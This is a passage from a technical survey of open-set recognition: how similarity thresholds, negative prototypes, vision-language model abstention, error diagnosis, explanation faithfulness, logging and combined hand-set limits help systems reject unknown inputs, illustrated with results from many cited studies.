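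A cosine threshold also has to suit the model's scale. In *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the average similarity between an image and the phrase for its own concept was only 0.30 for one version of CLIP, so a threshold of 0.60 would be far too strict. Because scales differ between models, Luo and colleagues calibrated a separate threshold for each of 37 CLIP-type models released between 2021 and 2025. They took 2,000 images from other datasets, found each one's highest similarity to any of 553 phrases, and set the threshold at the 1,901st smallest value. This applies conformal counting to unknowns and limits false acceptances to about 5%, but only for images like those 2,000.

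At these thresholds, individual models matched between 1.3% and 79.8% of 30,752 test images to their assigned concept. Newer models were not steadily better. Those released in 2022 averaged 73.6%, those from 2023 averaged 62.9%, and those from 2025 averaged 72.5%. The test measures how well the models recognise unusual concepts when given the right name, so it shows how a strict threshold can make them miss correct matches, but not how well they reject images of unlisted things.

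*Open Horizons* isolates the embedding's contribution by comparing CLIP's image network alone, without class names, with two convolutional networks. All three stayed frozen, and each got a simple classifier trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. The other four classes served as unknowns. The energy score in the table combines all six logits.

| Network | AUROC, energy score | AUROC, distance to nearest neighbours | Known images kept when the energy threshold rejects 95% of unknowns |
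|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.6% | 52.6% | 15.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 70.6% | 50.9% | 15.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 87.5% | 88.0% | 62.4% |

The distance rule was the best of the four scores tested on CLIP, although it was close to chance on the convolutional networks. A threshold on the highest softmax probability would have been very hard to guess, because rejecting 95% of unknowns required a threshold of 0.9995 with ResNet-50 and 0.9924 with CLIP. These results come from a student project that used one split of one small dataset, and CLIP's much larger training set probably included many pictures of the frogs and trucks that the test treated as unknown.

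Even with better embeddings, some unknown classes still look like known ones. *Beyond Retraining* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines an unknown class as anchored if a model assigns at least half of its images to the same known class. With CLIP, SigLIP and ALIGN, about half of the unknown classes were anchored. In Office-Home, a collection of 65 kinds of everyday object, CLIP assigned nearly all the keyboards to "computer". Such images can get confident scores and so pass a rejection threshold. According to Li and colleagues, training the network to separate them from the known class is risky because keyboards are related to computers, and the training distorts what the model has learned about both.

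They also compared thresholds, using the harmonic mean of accuracy on known classes and on unknowns. Averaged over six tasks, a cut-off at half the highest score gave 61.1% with CLIP and 50.0% with SigLIP. Their own procedure, BGAT, reshapes the scores of all the unlabelled test images to look more like bell curves, fits two curves to them, and puts the threshold midway between the two centres. It reached 77.4% with CLIP and 82.7% with SigLIP. Using the mean score as the threshold gave 75.1% and 75.5%, so with CLIP most of BGAT's gain came from setting the threshold from the data, which the mean also does.

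A second step finds the directions in the embedding space that confident unknowns share and partly removes them from every image. With this filter, CLIP scored 80.8% with BGAT and 80.3% with the crude half-maximum cut-off. The choice of threshold therefore made little difference, although the filter itself uses BGAT to pick the confident unknowns. The method needs a batch that contains both known and unknown images. Given a batch with no unknowns, BGAT would still fit two curves and reject any images that fell on the unknown side of the threshold.

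### Names for things outside the list

A user can also reject unknowns without a threshold, by adding names to the list and rejecting any image that best matches one of them. The added names act like a trained classifier's extra class or a negative prototype, but need no training. Miller and colleagues tried strings of random letters, such as "braxl". The table shows the effect of adding 2,500 of them. With neither the added strings nor a threshold, each model accepts every unknown.

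| Model | Unknowns still accepted | Accuracy on known images before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 70.2% | 62.1% | 57.3% |
| ALIGN | 75.5% | 65.2% | 61.2% |
| CoCa | 68.7% | 63.4% | 58.2% |
| ImageBind | 45.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |
| SigLIP | 52.2% | 75.7% | 69.0% |
| LanguageBind | 42.5% | 78.5% | 69.1% |

For some models, the strings caught mostly unknowns that a threshold would have rejected anyway, so combining the two methods added little. At a threshold that kept 95% of each model's remaining correct answers, the share of accepted answers that were correct rose only from 46.2% to 49.8% for CLIP, compared with a rise from 54.7% to 68.2% for LanguageBind.

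Random vectors, which skip the text network, have even less predictable effects. Miller and colleagues added 100 of them to Detic, a program that locates objects in photographs. This eliminated every false acceptance but left only 371 of its 14,670 correct detections. Users can't easily predict from the number of added names how much of the embedding space those names will cover.

When Miller and colleagues added related classes from WordNet to the list of names, the models became worse both at naming known images and at separating them from unknowns. Each added name is one more that a known image can match by mistake. The same problem would affect a list of every noun in the dictionary, even though such a list would in theory leave no unknowns. Later research has concentrated on choosing the negative names well; Luo and colleagues cite NegLabel (2024) and InterNeg (2026) as examples.

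### Answers in words

Generative models such as GPT-4o take an image with a written instruction and reply in text, so a user can ask them to answer "unknown" when no class fits. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, gave six such models the ten CIFAR-10 class names and 3,000 ImageNet photographs, 1,200 of which belonged to none of those classes. GPT-4o-mini accepted 2.6% of the unknown images and rejected about 2% of the known ones. Qwen 2.5 72B did slightly better on both counts. Llama 3.2 11B rejected almost no known images but accepted 28% of the unknown ones.

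Specialised images gave very different results. Wang and Nalisnick asked the same models to label heart recordings as normal or abnormal and to answer "unknown" if a picture did not look like a recording or fitted neither label. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 500 pictures of random lines, but its precision of 0.36 means it also rejected about 890 of the 1,000 real recordings. Qwen 2 7B, a smaller model, made almost no errors of either kind. Because "unknown" covered both novelty and ambiguity, it is unclear from the answer alone whether GPT-4o-mini mistook the recordings for something else or could not diagnose them.

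The reply is also the only output available to inspect. As a substitute score, Wang and Nalisnick propose having the model caption the image 20 times and measuring how much the captions differ. Among corrupted photographs, those that the models rejected had more varied captions. For pictures of galaxies that human volunteers disagreed about, the captions stayed uniform and the option to reject barely helped.

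These models may do worse with a longer list of known classes. Li and colleagues compared GPT-4o with their CLIP system on the same harmonic mean. With 25 known classes of everyday objects, GPT-4o scored 89.2% and the CLIP system 89.5%. With 65 kinds of flower, the scores were 53.5% and 70.2%, and with 100 classes of clip art, 55.0% and 83.2%. However, the subject of the images also changed between tests, and the CLIP system could set its threshold from the whole test set, while GPT-4o judged each image alone.

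Matching replies to the class list is another source of error. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL and two other models all 1,000 ImageNet names, and the models sometimes answered with a name outside the list. Replacing each such answer with the closest listed name raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 52.8% to 62.8%, and GPT-4o's from 81.3% to 82.4%. In an open-set system this replacement would be risky, because an answer outside the list may correctly name an object from an unknown class. Even in this test, the closest listed name was right for only 39% of Qwen3-VL's answers outside the list.

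Other researchers remove the correct option from multiple-choice questions. In 2024, Miyai, Yang and colleagues, in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, counted a success only when a model chose the correct option when it was present and declined to answer when it was absent. Adding "None of the above" can shift the boundary between answering and declining in opposite directions in different models. It raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 0.6% to 38.8%, hardly changed GPT-4V's (49.0% to 50.5%), and lowered LLaVA-NeXT-34B's from 53.2% to 29.9%.

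Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When No Answer Is Correct*, ran a similar test on newer models with questions about videos. These are some of their results on EgoSchema, a set of first-person videos. The first three columns of figures show how often the model detected that the correct option was missing, with increasing amounts of prompting. The last column shows its accuracy when that option was present.

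| Model | No hint | Told it may answer "none" | "None of the above" offered | Accuracy with the correct option present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.4% | 52.6% | 60.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 28.0% | 31.0% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 1.6% | 23.2% | 21.0% | 74.6% |
| InternVL3 8B | 0.0% | 2.2% | 9.6% | 79.2% |

InternVL3 was the most accurate of these four models and the worst at rejecting. On another set of videos, asking Qwen3-VL to check each option step by step made it choose "None of the above" 48.2% of the time, up from 17.4%, but its replies grew from about 8 tokens (pieces of words) to more than 1,000. No setting offered "None of the above" alongside the correct option, so a model that always chose it would have scored 100%, and the results don't show how often the models would reject a correct option.

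Whether newer models abstain also depends heavily on the prompt. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on science questions, about half of which they had made unanswerable, for instance by masking part of the image. This is a broader task than recognising classes from a list. Under an ordinary prompt that left the models free to abstain, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 1.2% of the unanswerable questions and GPT-5 on 4.9%. A prompt that spelled out consequences for wrong answers raised these figures to 41.7% and 37.2% respectively. Accuracy on the answerable questions fell by 1 percentage point for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 6.5 points for GPT-5.

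*TRAPSBench* (2026) suggests that impossible questions are harder to detect from images than from wording. The sixteen models it tested, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, typically detected them about four times as often when the wording revealed the problem as when the visual evidence was missing.

Madhusudhan and colleagues also asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, which gives the user a number to threshold. But asking for the rating changed the answers even with no threshold applied. Under the ordinary prompt, it raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 1.2% to 26.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 4.9% to 39.0% for GPT-5.

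## Tracing a wrong decision to its cause

An engineer investigating a mistake made with a similarity threshold can check the quantities it uses one at a time. If a model answers only in words, the engineer may have only the reply to examine.

### Diagnosing an error at a threshold

Some apparent errors turn out to be wrong labels, so the engineer should first confirm that the decision was wrong. The diagnosis can then follow the decision from the input to the cut-off:

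1. Compare the input's sharpness, size and lighting with those of the images behind the threshold.
2. Look at the stored examples nearest to the input, and at their labels.
3. Test the prototype by leaving out each of its examples in turn and computing the score again.
4. Note the distance between the score and the threshold, s − τ. Then count how many other decisions would change if τ moved far enough to correct this one.
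5. Replay the decision with one part changed and the rest fixed, for example with a sharper photograph, another τ or another network.

If replaying a wrong decision with a change reverses it, that change would have been enough to prevent the error. Several changes may each reverse the decision, so replays are better for finding possible repairs than for finding a single cause.

The table applies these steps to R and Q from the three-class example. The scores and τ = 0.60 are unchanged, and the other figures are also invented.

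| Step | R (known, rejected) | Q (unknown, accepted) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | blurred | sharp |
| Similarity to nearest stored examples | 0.41 to 0.50, all class 2 | 0.55 to 0.63, all class 1 |
| Score with one example left out | 0.53 to 0.56 | 0.69 to 0.72 |
| Distance from τ | −0.05 | +0.11 |
| τ that corrects the error | 0.55 | just above 0.71 |
| Known inputs rejected at that τ (8% now) | 5% | 38% |
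| Unknowns accepted at that τ (4% now) | 6% | 1% |
| Score with a sharper photograph | 0.74 | no sharper one needed |
| Score with another network | 0.57 | 0.48 |

R is a margin error. It falls just short of the threshold τ, and lowering τ slightly would accept it but also cause a few more false acceptances. A sharper photograph would correct the error without affecting any other decision. The same combination of poor images and a strict threshold caused most of the false rejections in the study of degraded faces.

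The error on Q comes from the embedding. The photograph is good, the prototype doesn't depend on any one odd example, and the only τ that rejects Q would also reject 38% of known inputs, which few users would accept. Only the replay with another network offers a fix. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite the view that deep open-set systems detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. That view fits both errors. Blur removes familiar features from R, while Q has the features of class 1 and whatever is new about it has little effect.

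Errors like Q's can be concentrated in a few classes. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) describes a system that identifies which AI image generator made a picture. The system had an AUROC of 0.896 on generators left out of its training, but it failed to reject most images from three of them (Midjourney 6, DALL·E 3 and Grok-2) and assigned them to known generators with high confidence. The known generators included Midjourney 7. Errors can also be concentrated among confident decisions. In one test by Chen and colleagues, a bird classifier accepted 16.3% of all unknowns but 44.2% of those it gave a probability of at least 0.9.

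The four checks in the EGUR-A method can help diagnose a wrong decision. Because the method keeps only the lowest of the four results, an engineer can see which check an image came closest to failing. The checks also catch different errors. On aircraft images, removing the check for closeness to the proposed class's own examples raised confident false acceptances from 24.1% to 61.9%, while the share of known images rejected fell only from 70% to 64%.

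### A visible threshold and an unexplained score

The system accepted Q because its score of 0.71 exceeds the threshold of 0.60, which anyone can verify. The visible threshold doesn't explain why the network placed Q so close to class 1, because the score is as hard to interpret as the network that computed it.

Some designs also make part of the score's calculation visible. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that never processes a whole face at once. One version cuts each photograph into 33 overlapping patches and compares every patch of one face with every patch of the other. The similarity score is the sum of these 1,089 comparisons, after rescaling. Average accuracy over seven tests was 95.07%, compared with 95.09% for an ordinary network with the same training data and loss.

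With such a network, an engineer could see that Q's score came mostly from, say, the area around the eyes. Ozturk and colleagues found that the nose and eyes usually contributed most, and that blurring the most important regions sharply lowered the similarity between different people. *Found in Translation* (2025) uses similarity maps for the same purpose. In one case, two different people had a similarity of 0.47 because the network treated the upper parts of their faces as alike. But comparing two patches still depends on an embedding, and the breakdown doesn't explain why the network gives two strangers' eyes similar embeddings.

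Another kind of explanation, a counterfactual, describes a small change to the input that would reverse the decision. For R, that change might be a slightly sharper outline. *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* (Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues, 2022) proposed counterfactuals for rejections by prototype-based classifiers. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) extends the idea to any rejector by fitting a simple model to its decisions around one input. The resulting counterfactuals were short but identified fewer of the relevant features than the simple model did, and the paper leaves open whether people find either kind of explanation useful.

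*Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) uses the size of such a change to decide whether to reject an input. The system searches for a change that would move the input across a boundary between known classes and uses the distance as its score, so the same calculation produces the decision and the explanation. The method performed well, with an AUROC of 97.05% on CIFAR-100 and 92.55% on a set of 200 ImageNet classes. For large networks, however, it searches in the embedding space to save computation, and a change there is a list of numbers that someone still has to relate to the picture.

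### Reading a generated threshold

A negative prototype removes the fixed τ, but an engineer can still recover an effective threshold for each query. In Huang and colleagues' method, this threshold is θ, the query's similarity to the negative prototype. The engineer can then diagnose a wrong decision using the difference s − θ instead of s − τ.

In the earlier example, the negative prototype corrected the errors on Q and R but led the system to accept S, an unknown drawing. One useful replay replaces the trained generator with the plain average of the class prototypes. If the three prototypes have length one and a similarity of 0.30 to each other, the results are:

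| Input | Score | θ from the generator | θ from the plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q, unknown | 0.71 | 0.78 (reject) | 0.66 (accept) |
| R, known | 0.55 | 0.40 (accept) | 0.53 (accept) |
| S, unknown | 0.45 | 0.35 (accept) | 0.41 (accept) |

The generator is responsible for the rejection of Q, because the system accepts Q without it. The system accepts S with or without the generator, which suggests that this error comes from the form of the rule. Replaying S with a fixed threshold of 0.60 supports this, since that rule requires a minimum similarity and rejects S.

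With a fixed threshold, a mislabelled example of class 3 affects only the similarity to class 3, but with a negative prototype it can also shift θ and so change the decision on an image that resembles class 1. When checking the prototypes, the engineer should therefore leave out examples from every class in the task, regenerate the negative prototype each time, and see whether the decision changes. This can reveal which example moved the threshold. The generator responds to that example as it does because of its training on simulated tasks, and tracing the cause within that training requires the methods that engineers use for any trained network.

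### Inferring the cause inside one network

An integrated network may return only a class name or "unknown", and it has no separate rejector to examine. An engineer has four main ways to infer the cause of an error:

- Attribution estimates how much each part of the input, such as a word or a patch of pixels, contributed to the output.
- A search for the nearest training examples shows which images or texts the network treats as similar. Influence functions go further and estimate how much each training example affected the decision. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) notes that they normally require the training data and labels.
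- Ablation removes part of the input, or switches off part of the network, and runs the decision again.
- Retraining without the suspected examples is the most direct test, and the most expensive. Two networks can also differ because of their random starting values, so one retrained network is weak evidence.

Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, used attribution on a network that reads cancer pathology reports and has an extra class for abstaining. They required 97% accuracy on the reports it answered, and to reach this for tumour type, the network abstained on 78.5% of reports. To find out why, they computed each word's contribution in about 13,000 lung cancer reports and about as many breast cancer reports, then looked for patterns across them.

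They inferred four sources of error: classes that contain one another, wrong labels, missing information and conflicting evidence. For example, squamous cell carcinoma is a type of non-small cell carcinoma, but the network was trained to treat them as unrelated classes and abstained on 99% of reports with the broader label. Some labels may have come from documents that the network never received. A threshold log would not have revealed either problem. The evidence about abstention is indirect, because for reports on which the network abstained, the analysis used the class with the next-highest score, and the reasons for favouring that class may differ from the reasons for abstaining.

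An explanation of why a classifier chose a class can be a poor explanation of why a detector rejected the input. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, using a classifier for 50 kinds of animal and five rejection scores. They rebuilt the network's internal features from a limited set of learned concepts, such as a patch of dog fur, and measured how much of the original performance above chance remained. Concepts learned for the classifier alone preserved 98% to 99% of its accuracy above chance but only 67% to 77% of the detectors' AUROC above chance. Learning the concepts for both tasks together raised the AUROC figure to between 94% and 97%.

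Choi and colleagues then compared individual errors with the average concept pattern of correctly accepted images. One picture from a collection of unknown scenes was accepted as a collie because it scored as high for "furry dog skin" as collies usually do, and the picture did show such fur. They call errors like this understandable. In such a case, there may be as much reason to doubt the label "unknown" as to doubt the network.

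### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the system relied on. The usual test deletes the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and measures how fast the score falls. A second test inserts those parts into an otherwise empty input and measures how fast the score rises.

*Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) applies both tests to anomaly detectors on 33 tabular datasets. Its own detector, WAND, projects the data onto many directions and scores a point by how far it sticks out along them. The directions where the point sticks out most, called witnesses, also serve as the explanation. In the table, faithfulness is the insertion result minus the deletion result, so the maximum is 1 and a random explanation should score about 0.

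| Explanation | Detector it explains | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Witness directions | WAND | 0.63 |
| SHAP | WAND | 0.52 |
| LIME | WAND | 0.34 |
| ECOD's own | ECOD | 0.29 |
| Isolation Forest's own | Isolation Forest | 0.03 |
| Random | WAND | 0.00 |

SHAP and LIME are general methods that explain a detector's output by querying it repeatedly (here about 9,700 and 600 times per point, respectively). WAND's explanation was better and needed no extra queries. But an explanation that comes from the detector's own workings can still be unfaithful. Isolation Forest, one of the strongest detectors in the comparison, produced explanations barely better than random ones.

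Deletion tests are especially hard to interpret when the system's task is to reject unfamiliar inputs. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) points out that the altered inputs are themselves unlike the training data. If a grey square covers part of a known image, the familiarity score may fall because the square hides something important or because the training data contained no grey squares.

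D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026), in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, examined six systems that detect crimes and accidents in surveillance video. They removed selected content from a graph of people, actions and outcomes, then used a generator to rebuild each video's features. Removing every chain that led to an outcome lowered AUROC by 4.2 to 6.8 points. As a control, they removed the same number of items at random, which changed AUROC by at most 1.5 points, although the features moved about as far.

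They also showed that the measured effect depends partly on how they trained the audit tool. When they trained the generator to make the targeted removals stand out, random removals often did as much damage or more, and only one of the six detectors clearly passed the test. When they dropped a similar objective from the training of the graph's embedding, targeted and random removals had the same small effect. The method also describes a detector's behaviour over a whole dataset, so it can't diagnose a single decision like the one on Q.

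In the same paper, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev warn about written explanations. When they told a vision-language model to ignore a person in a robbery video, its explanation changed but still mentioned that person. Its anomaly score hardly changed, so the score did not depend on the explanation.

Deletion test results also depend on other factors. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) ranks more than 15 attribution methods and finds that the ranking depends on what replaces the deleted pixels, such as noise, a blank or a local average. In *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026), the deletion result correlated at 0.76 with the strength of the original detection, so it partly measured confidence. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) describes scores so close to their maximum that a deletion test ranked the detectors in the opposite order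 to every other measure. The paper's alternative test removes each of 64 patches separately and checks whether removing the patches rated most important has the largest effects. This should suit confident errors like Q's better, because it depends only on the order of the effects.

Insertion and deletion can also disagree. Ozturk and colleagues tested xSSAB, a method that explains ordinary face networks, on the LFW collection of photographs. Its insertion score was 0.660, about the same as the 0.658 for random explanations, but its deletion score was 0.481 against 0.658 (lower is better), clearly better than random. The conflict arises partly from how faithfulness is defined. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that researchers use many measures of faithfulness that are not equivalent, and that anyone who uses one must justify the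 choice.

Tests of explanations often leave out the system's errors, which is a more serious gap for diagnosis. *NLLog* (2026), which detects anomalies in computer logs, tests its explanations on one dataset using only the anomalies the system caught. Removing the top-ranked sentences lowered the scores of these anomalies by an average of 0.55. The test left out the missed anomalies because their scores were already near zero, which made this measure of the drop in score unstable. It therefore doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful for the misses, which are the cases an engineer would investigate.

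Explanation methods also have difficulty with inputs from outside the training distribution, which include all unknowns. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) finds that random explanations of text classifiers sometimes outperform several attribution methods on texts from a new source.

A faithful explanation of a wrong decision should reveal the mistake, so it may well disagree with the truth. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) reports that its explanations name the true type of anomaly in 73.8% of cases and takes this as a sign that they are largely faithful, but this figure measures agreement with the truth rather than faithfulness. A better test for diagnosis would include wrong decisions and compare each explanation with random deletions of the same size.

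### An improved average and a failed rejector

Engineers can often locate a fault by measuring the parts of a system separately, even when they can't explain its individual decisions. If they rely on a single overall measure, they may blame the wrong part. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Residual Community Prototypes Under-Reject Held-Out Malware Families in FCG-MFD*. Their system assigns malicious programs to known families and should reject programs from any other family. A network turns the pattern of calls between a program's functions into an embedding, and the system decides whether to reject the program based on the embedding's distance to the nearest family's prototype.

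They added eight features that describe how the functions form clusters, called communities. For comparison, they built a version with eight features that describe the general size and shape of the call pattern. They treated each of five families in turn as the unknown one, with three training runs for each. Among the known programs that the system accepted, the community features improved classification in all five cases, raising macro F1 by an average of 0.014. Based on this result alone, the new features appear to have helped.

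The results for rejection look very different. The last column replaces the distance with the classifier's entropy.

| Measure | Size and shape | Communities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.520 | 0.532 | 0.615 |
| Known programs rejected when catching 95% of unknowns | 89.4% | 91.6% | 71.0% |

With the community features, the system would have had to reject 91.60% of known programs to catch 95% of unknown ones. This rate was higher than with the size-and-shape features for every family. At the threshold that Zhu and colleagues set using known programs, the system rejected only 4.48% of unknowns. The effect of the community features on AUROC ranged from a gain of 0.113 for one family to a loss of 0.077 for another.

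Both halves of the result can hold because a program's family name depends on which prototype is nearest, while rejection depends on how near it is. For example, a program might be 3.0 from the prototype of its own family and 2.9 from that of another. If new features reduce the first distance to 2.5 and leave the second unchanged, the program gets the correct family name but also looks more familiar. An unknown program that moves in the same way becomes harder to reject.

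Zhu and colleagues could also rule out a badly calibrated threshold, since it accepted 94.9% of known programs, close to the intended 95%. The accepted unknowns lay inside the boundary by an average of 1.09 units, so most of these errors resemble Q's, and a small change in the threshold would not correct them. Program size may be one cause, since larger programs tended to get lower distances (a correlation of about −0.4), even though the researchers had tried to remove the influence of size from the community features. But the correlation doesn't establish that size caused the errors, and the classifier was weak even on known families, with a macro F1 of about 0.25.

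Zhu and colleagues had kept every program's score, so they could compare the two versions decision by decision. Of the 26,478 decisions on unknown programs, both versions accepted the same 93.7%, the community version alone rejected 613, and the size-and-shape version alone rejected 484. On known programs, the community version made 429 fewer decisions that were both accepted and correct. Its F1 still rose because that measure weights every family equally, regardless of size. With only five families, even an improvement in every family is weak evidence, because the smallest possible p-value was 0.0625.

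*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that the apparent advantage of training language models to abstain comes largely from better answers, not better decisions about when to answer, much as Feng and colleagues found for image classifiers. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) separates such effects by dividing a system's shortfall into unavoidable noise in the data, limits of the model, poor ranking of its own errors, chance variation from small samples, and changes in the conditions of use. A new threshold cannot repair poor ranking, but it may help when only the conditions have changed.

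### What to log

A diagnosis is possible only if the system has recorded enough to replay the decision. With a stored embedding, an engineer can test another threshold or prototype, but testing another network or a sharper image requires the original input. Keeping that input may be difficult for faces or medical records. Every design should log the input (or a secure reference to it), measures of its quality, the versions of the network and of any image processing, the decision, and the correct label if someone later establishes it. Each design also needs its own records:

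- For a similarity threshold, log the embedding, the similarity to every prototype, the nearest stored examples and the value of τ. Keep the examples behind each prototype and the scores that determined τ.
- For a score that combines several checks, log the result of each check before the system combines them.
- For a separate accept-or-reject output, log its value and cut-off along with the classifier's own confidence. Keep the rejector's training data, including any surrogate unknowns.
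- For a negative prototype, log θ and every prototype in the task, including all the negative ones, and note which of those gave the highest similarity. Keep the version of the generator and the labelled examples of every class.
- For an integrated network, log all the logits, including the one for "unknown", and the internal features. Keep the exact weights, the training data and labels, and the settings and random seeds needed to train it again.
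- For a model that answers in words, log the full prompt, the list and order of the options, the exact reply, the model version and the sampling settings. If software matches the reply to a class name, log the reply before and after matching.

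## Hand-set limits around a learned rule

A person can keep control of a trained rejector by setting one number by hand, such as a false rejection rate or a maximum distance, and letting training set everything else.

PROSER and SelectiveNet use the simplest design of this kind, a learned score with a calibrated cut-off. A person chooses what share of inputs to accept and doesn't have to interpret the cut-off itself.

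A developer could add the same step to a negative prototype. The prototype's rule amounts to a cut-off of zero on s − θ, where θ is the input's similarity to the negative prototype. In the three-class example, s − θ is 0.32 for P, −0.07 for Q, 0.15 for R and 0.10 for S, the unknown drawing that the system wrongly accepts. A cut-off of 0.12 would reject S and leave the other three decisions correct.

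This repair is unreliable because the difference can be large even when both similarities are small. An input with a similarity of 0.10 to its nearest class and −0.10 to the negative prototype has a difference of 0.20, so it passes more easily than R, although it resembles nothing in the task. Rejecting such inputs reliably requires a limit on s itself.

### Two tests, either of which can reject

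One way to add a hand-set limit is to run it alongside the learned rejector and reject any input that fails either test. The combination accepts no more unknowns than either test would alone with the same cut-off, but it may wrongly reject more known inputs, so the developer has to allow for that.

Suppose each test falsely rejects 2.5% of known inputs, or 25 in every 1,000. If the two tests reject entirely different inputs, the system loses 50. If ten inputs fail both tests, it loses 40, and if the same 25 fail both, it loses only 25. In general,

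P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) ≤ 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%.

The 5% limit holds however closely the tests are related. The shares need not be equal, so a developer could give 4% to the test that catches more unknowns and 1% to the other.

Splitting the 5% budget makes each test more lenient than it would be with the full 5%, and a smaller share takes more data to calibrate. Conformal counting needs at least 19 held-out examples for a rate of 5% and at least 39 for 2.5%.

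In *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?*, Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026) used this design to recognize types of adapters, the small private add-ons that many companies train for public language models. They studied whether someone who can run the public model can tell which type of adapter a service uses by comparing the service's outputs with the public model's. The known classes were three sizes of LoRA, a common type of adapter, and the unknowns were other sizes of LoRA, variants of it and other designs.

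The learned rejector combines eight measurements, including the classifier's top probability and several distances, into one score. It was trained using known classes, left out one at a time, as surrogate unknowns. The second test limits the distance to the nearest known class, giving less weight to deviations in directions where the known adapters naturally vary. Each test got half of a 5% budget. The table shows AUROC for each score and for the combination, then how many unknowns the system rejected at its fixed cut-offs.

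| Unknown adapters | Learned score | Distance | Combined | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IA³, a different design | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 15 of 15 |
| LoRA, size varying by layer | 0.564 | 0.901 | 0.870 | 13 of 15 |
| LoRA, other sizes | 0.942 | 0.708 | 0.889 | 42 of 60 |
| LoRA, attached to other parts of the model | 0.939 | 0.653 | 0.865 | 8 of 15 |
| DoRA, a close variant of LoRA | 0.486 | 0.350 | 0.447 | 0 of 15 |
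| LoRA with a retrained output layer | 0.541 | 0.329 | 0.499 | 0 of 15 |

The combination never beats the better score, but where one score is good and the other poor, it stays much closer to the good one. This helps a developer who doesn't know which unknowns will turn up. Across all the unknowns together, adding the distance limit did not improve on the learned score alone. Yao and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.804 for the combination and compare it with 0.508 for the learned score alone, but the lower figure comes from an earlier experiment with fewer training runs. Averaging the table's groups, weighted by size, gives 0.811 for the learned score alone on the same data.

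Combining two weak tests also doesn't help when both miss the same cases. The system rejected none of the DoRA adapters and none of the adapters with a retrained output layer. In 29 of these 30 cases, the classifier gave one of the known LoRA sizes a probability of at least 80%.

The system also exceeded its budget for rejecting known cases, rejecting 6 of 45 (13%) where the plan allowed 5%. Adding the tests' shares to get the total is valid, so at least one test must have exceeded its share. This probably happened because the cut-offs came from only two training runs per adapter size, too few to estimate a rate of 2.5%. The excess may also be partly bad luck, because each adapter in the test supplied three of the 45 cases, so the six rejections could come from as few as two adapters.

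### A minimum similarity for the negative prototype

In this version of the three-class example, the system uses a minimum similarity of 0.50 as well as the negative prototype. It accepts an input only if s is at least as high as both θ and 0.50, so the effective threshold is the larger of the two. The table includes a fifth input, T, a photograph of class 2 that is blurrier than R.

| Input | What it is | s | θ | Threshold that counts | Decision |
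|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | known, class 1 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.50 | class 1 (correct) |
| Q | unknown | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.78 | reject (correct) |
| R | known, class 2, blurred | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.50 | class 2 (correct) |
| S | unknown, a drawing | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.50 | reject (correct) |
| T | known, class 2, very blurred | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.50 | reject (false rejection) |

The first four decisions are now all correct, which neither rule could achieve alone. The minimum can be lower than the original threshold of 0.60 because it no longer has to exclude close lookalikes such as Q, only inputs that are far from every class. The system now accepts only inputs within 60 degrees of some prototype.

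The minimum wrongly rejects T, which the negative prototype would have accepted. Lowering the minimum to 0.46 would accept T and still reject S, but no minimum could accept a known input at 0.44 and also reject S, which scores higher. This is the same conflict as the one between Q and R, but at lower scores and among inputs that are probably rarer.

The minimum guarantees that the system will never assign an input to a class when their similarity is below 0.50, whatever the trained generator does. It does not guarantee that the assigned class is correct. If the generator placed the negative prototype badly and θ for Q fell to 0.65, the system would accept Q, and the minimum would not prevent this.

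### Training for the threshold

In the designs above, a person sets the limit after training. Training can also account for how that limit will be set, as *Open-Set Biometrics* does for systems that search a gallery of enrolled people.

Evaluations of such searches, including those by the US standards agency NIST, commonly report two error rates. The false positive identification rate is the false acceptance rate for searches. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for enrolled people that fail to return the right person. The evaluator fixes the first rate, say at 1%, finds the threshold that produces it, and reports the second rate at that threshold. This lets readers compare systems whose similarity scores have different scales.

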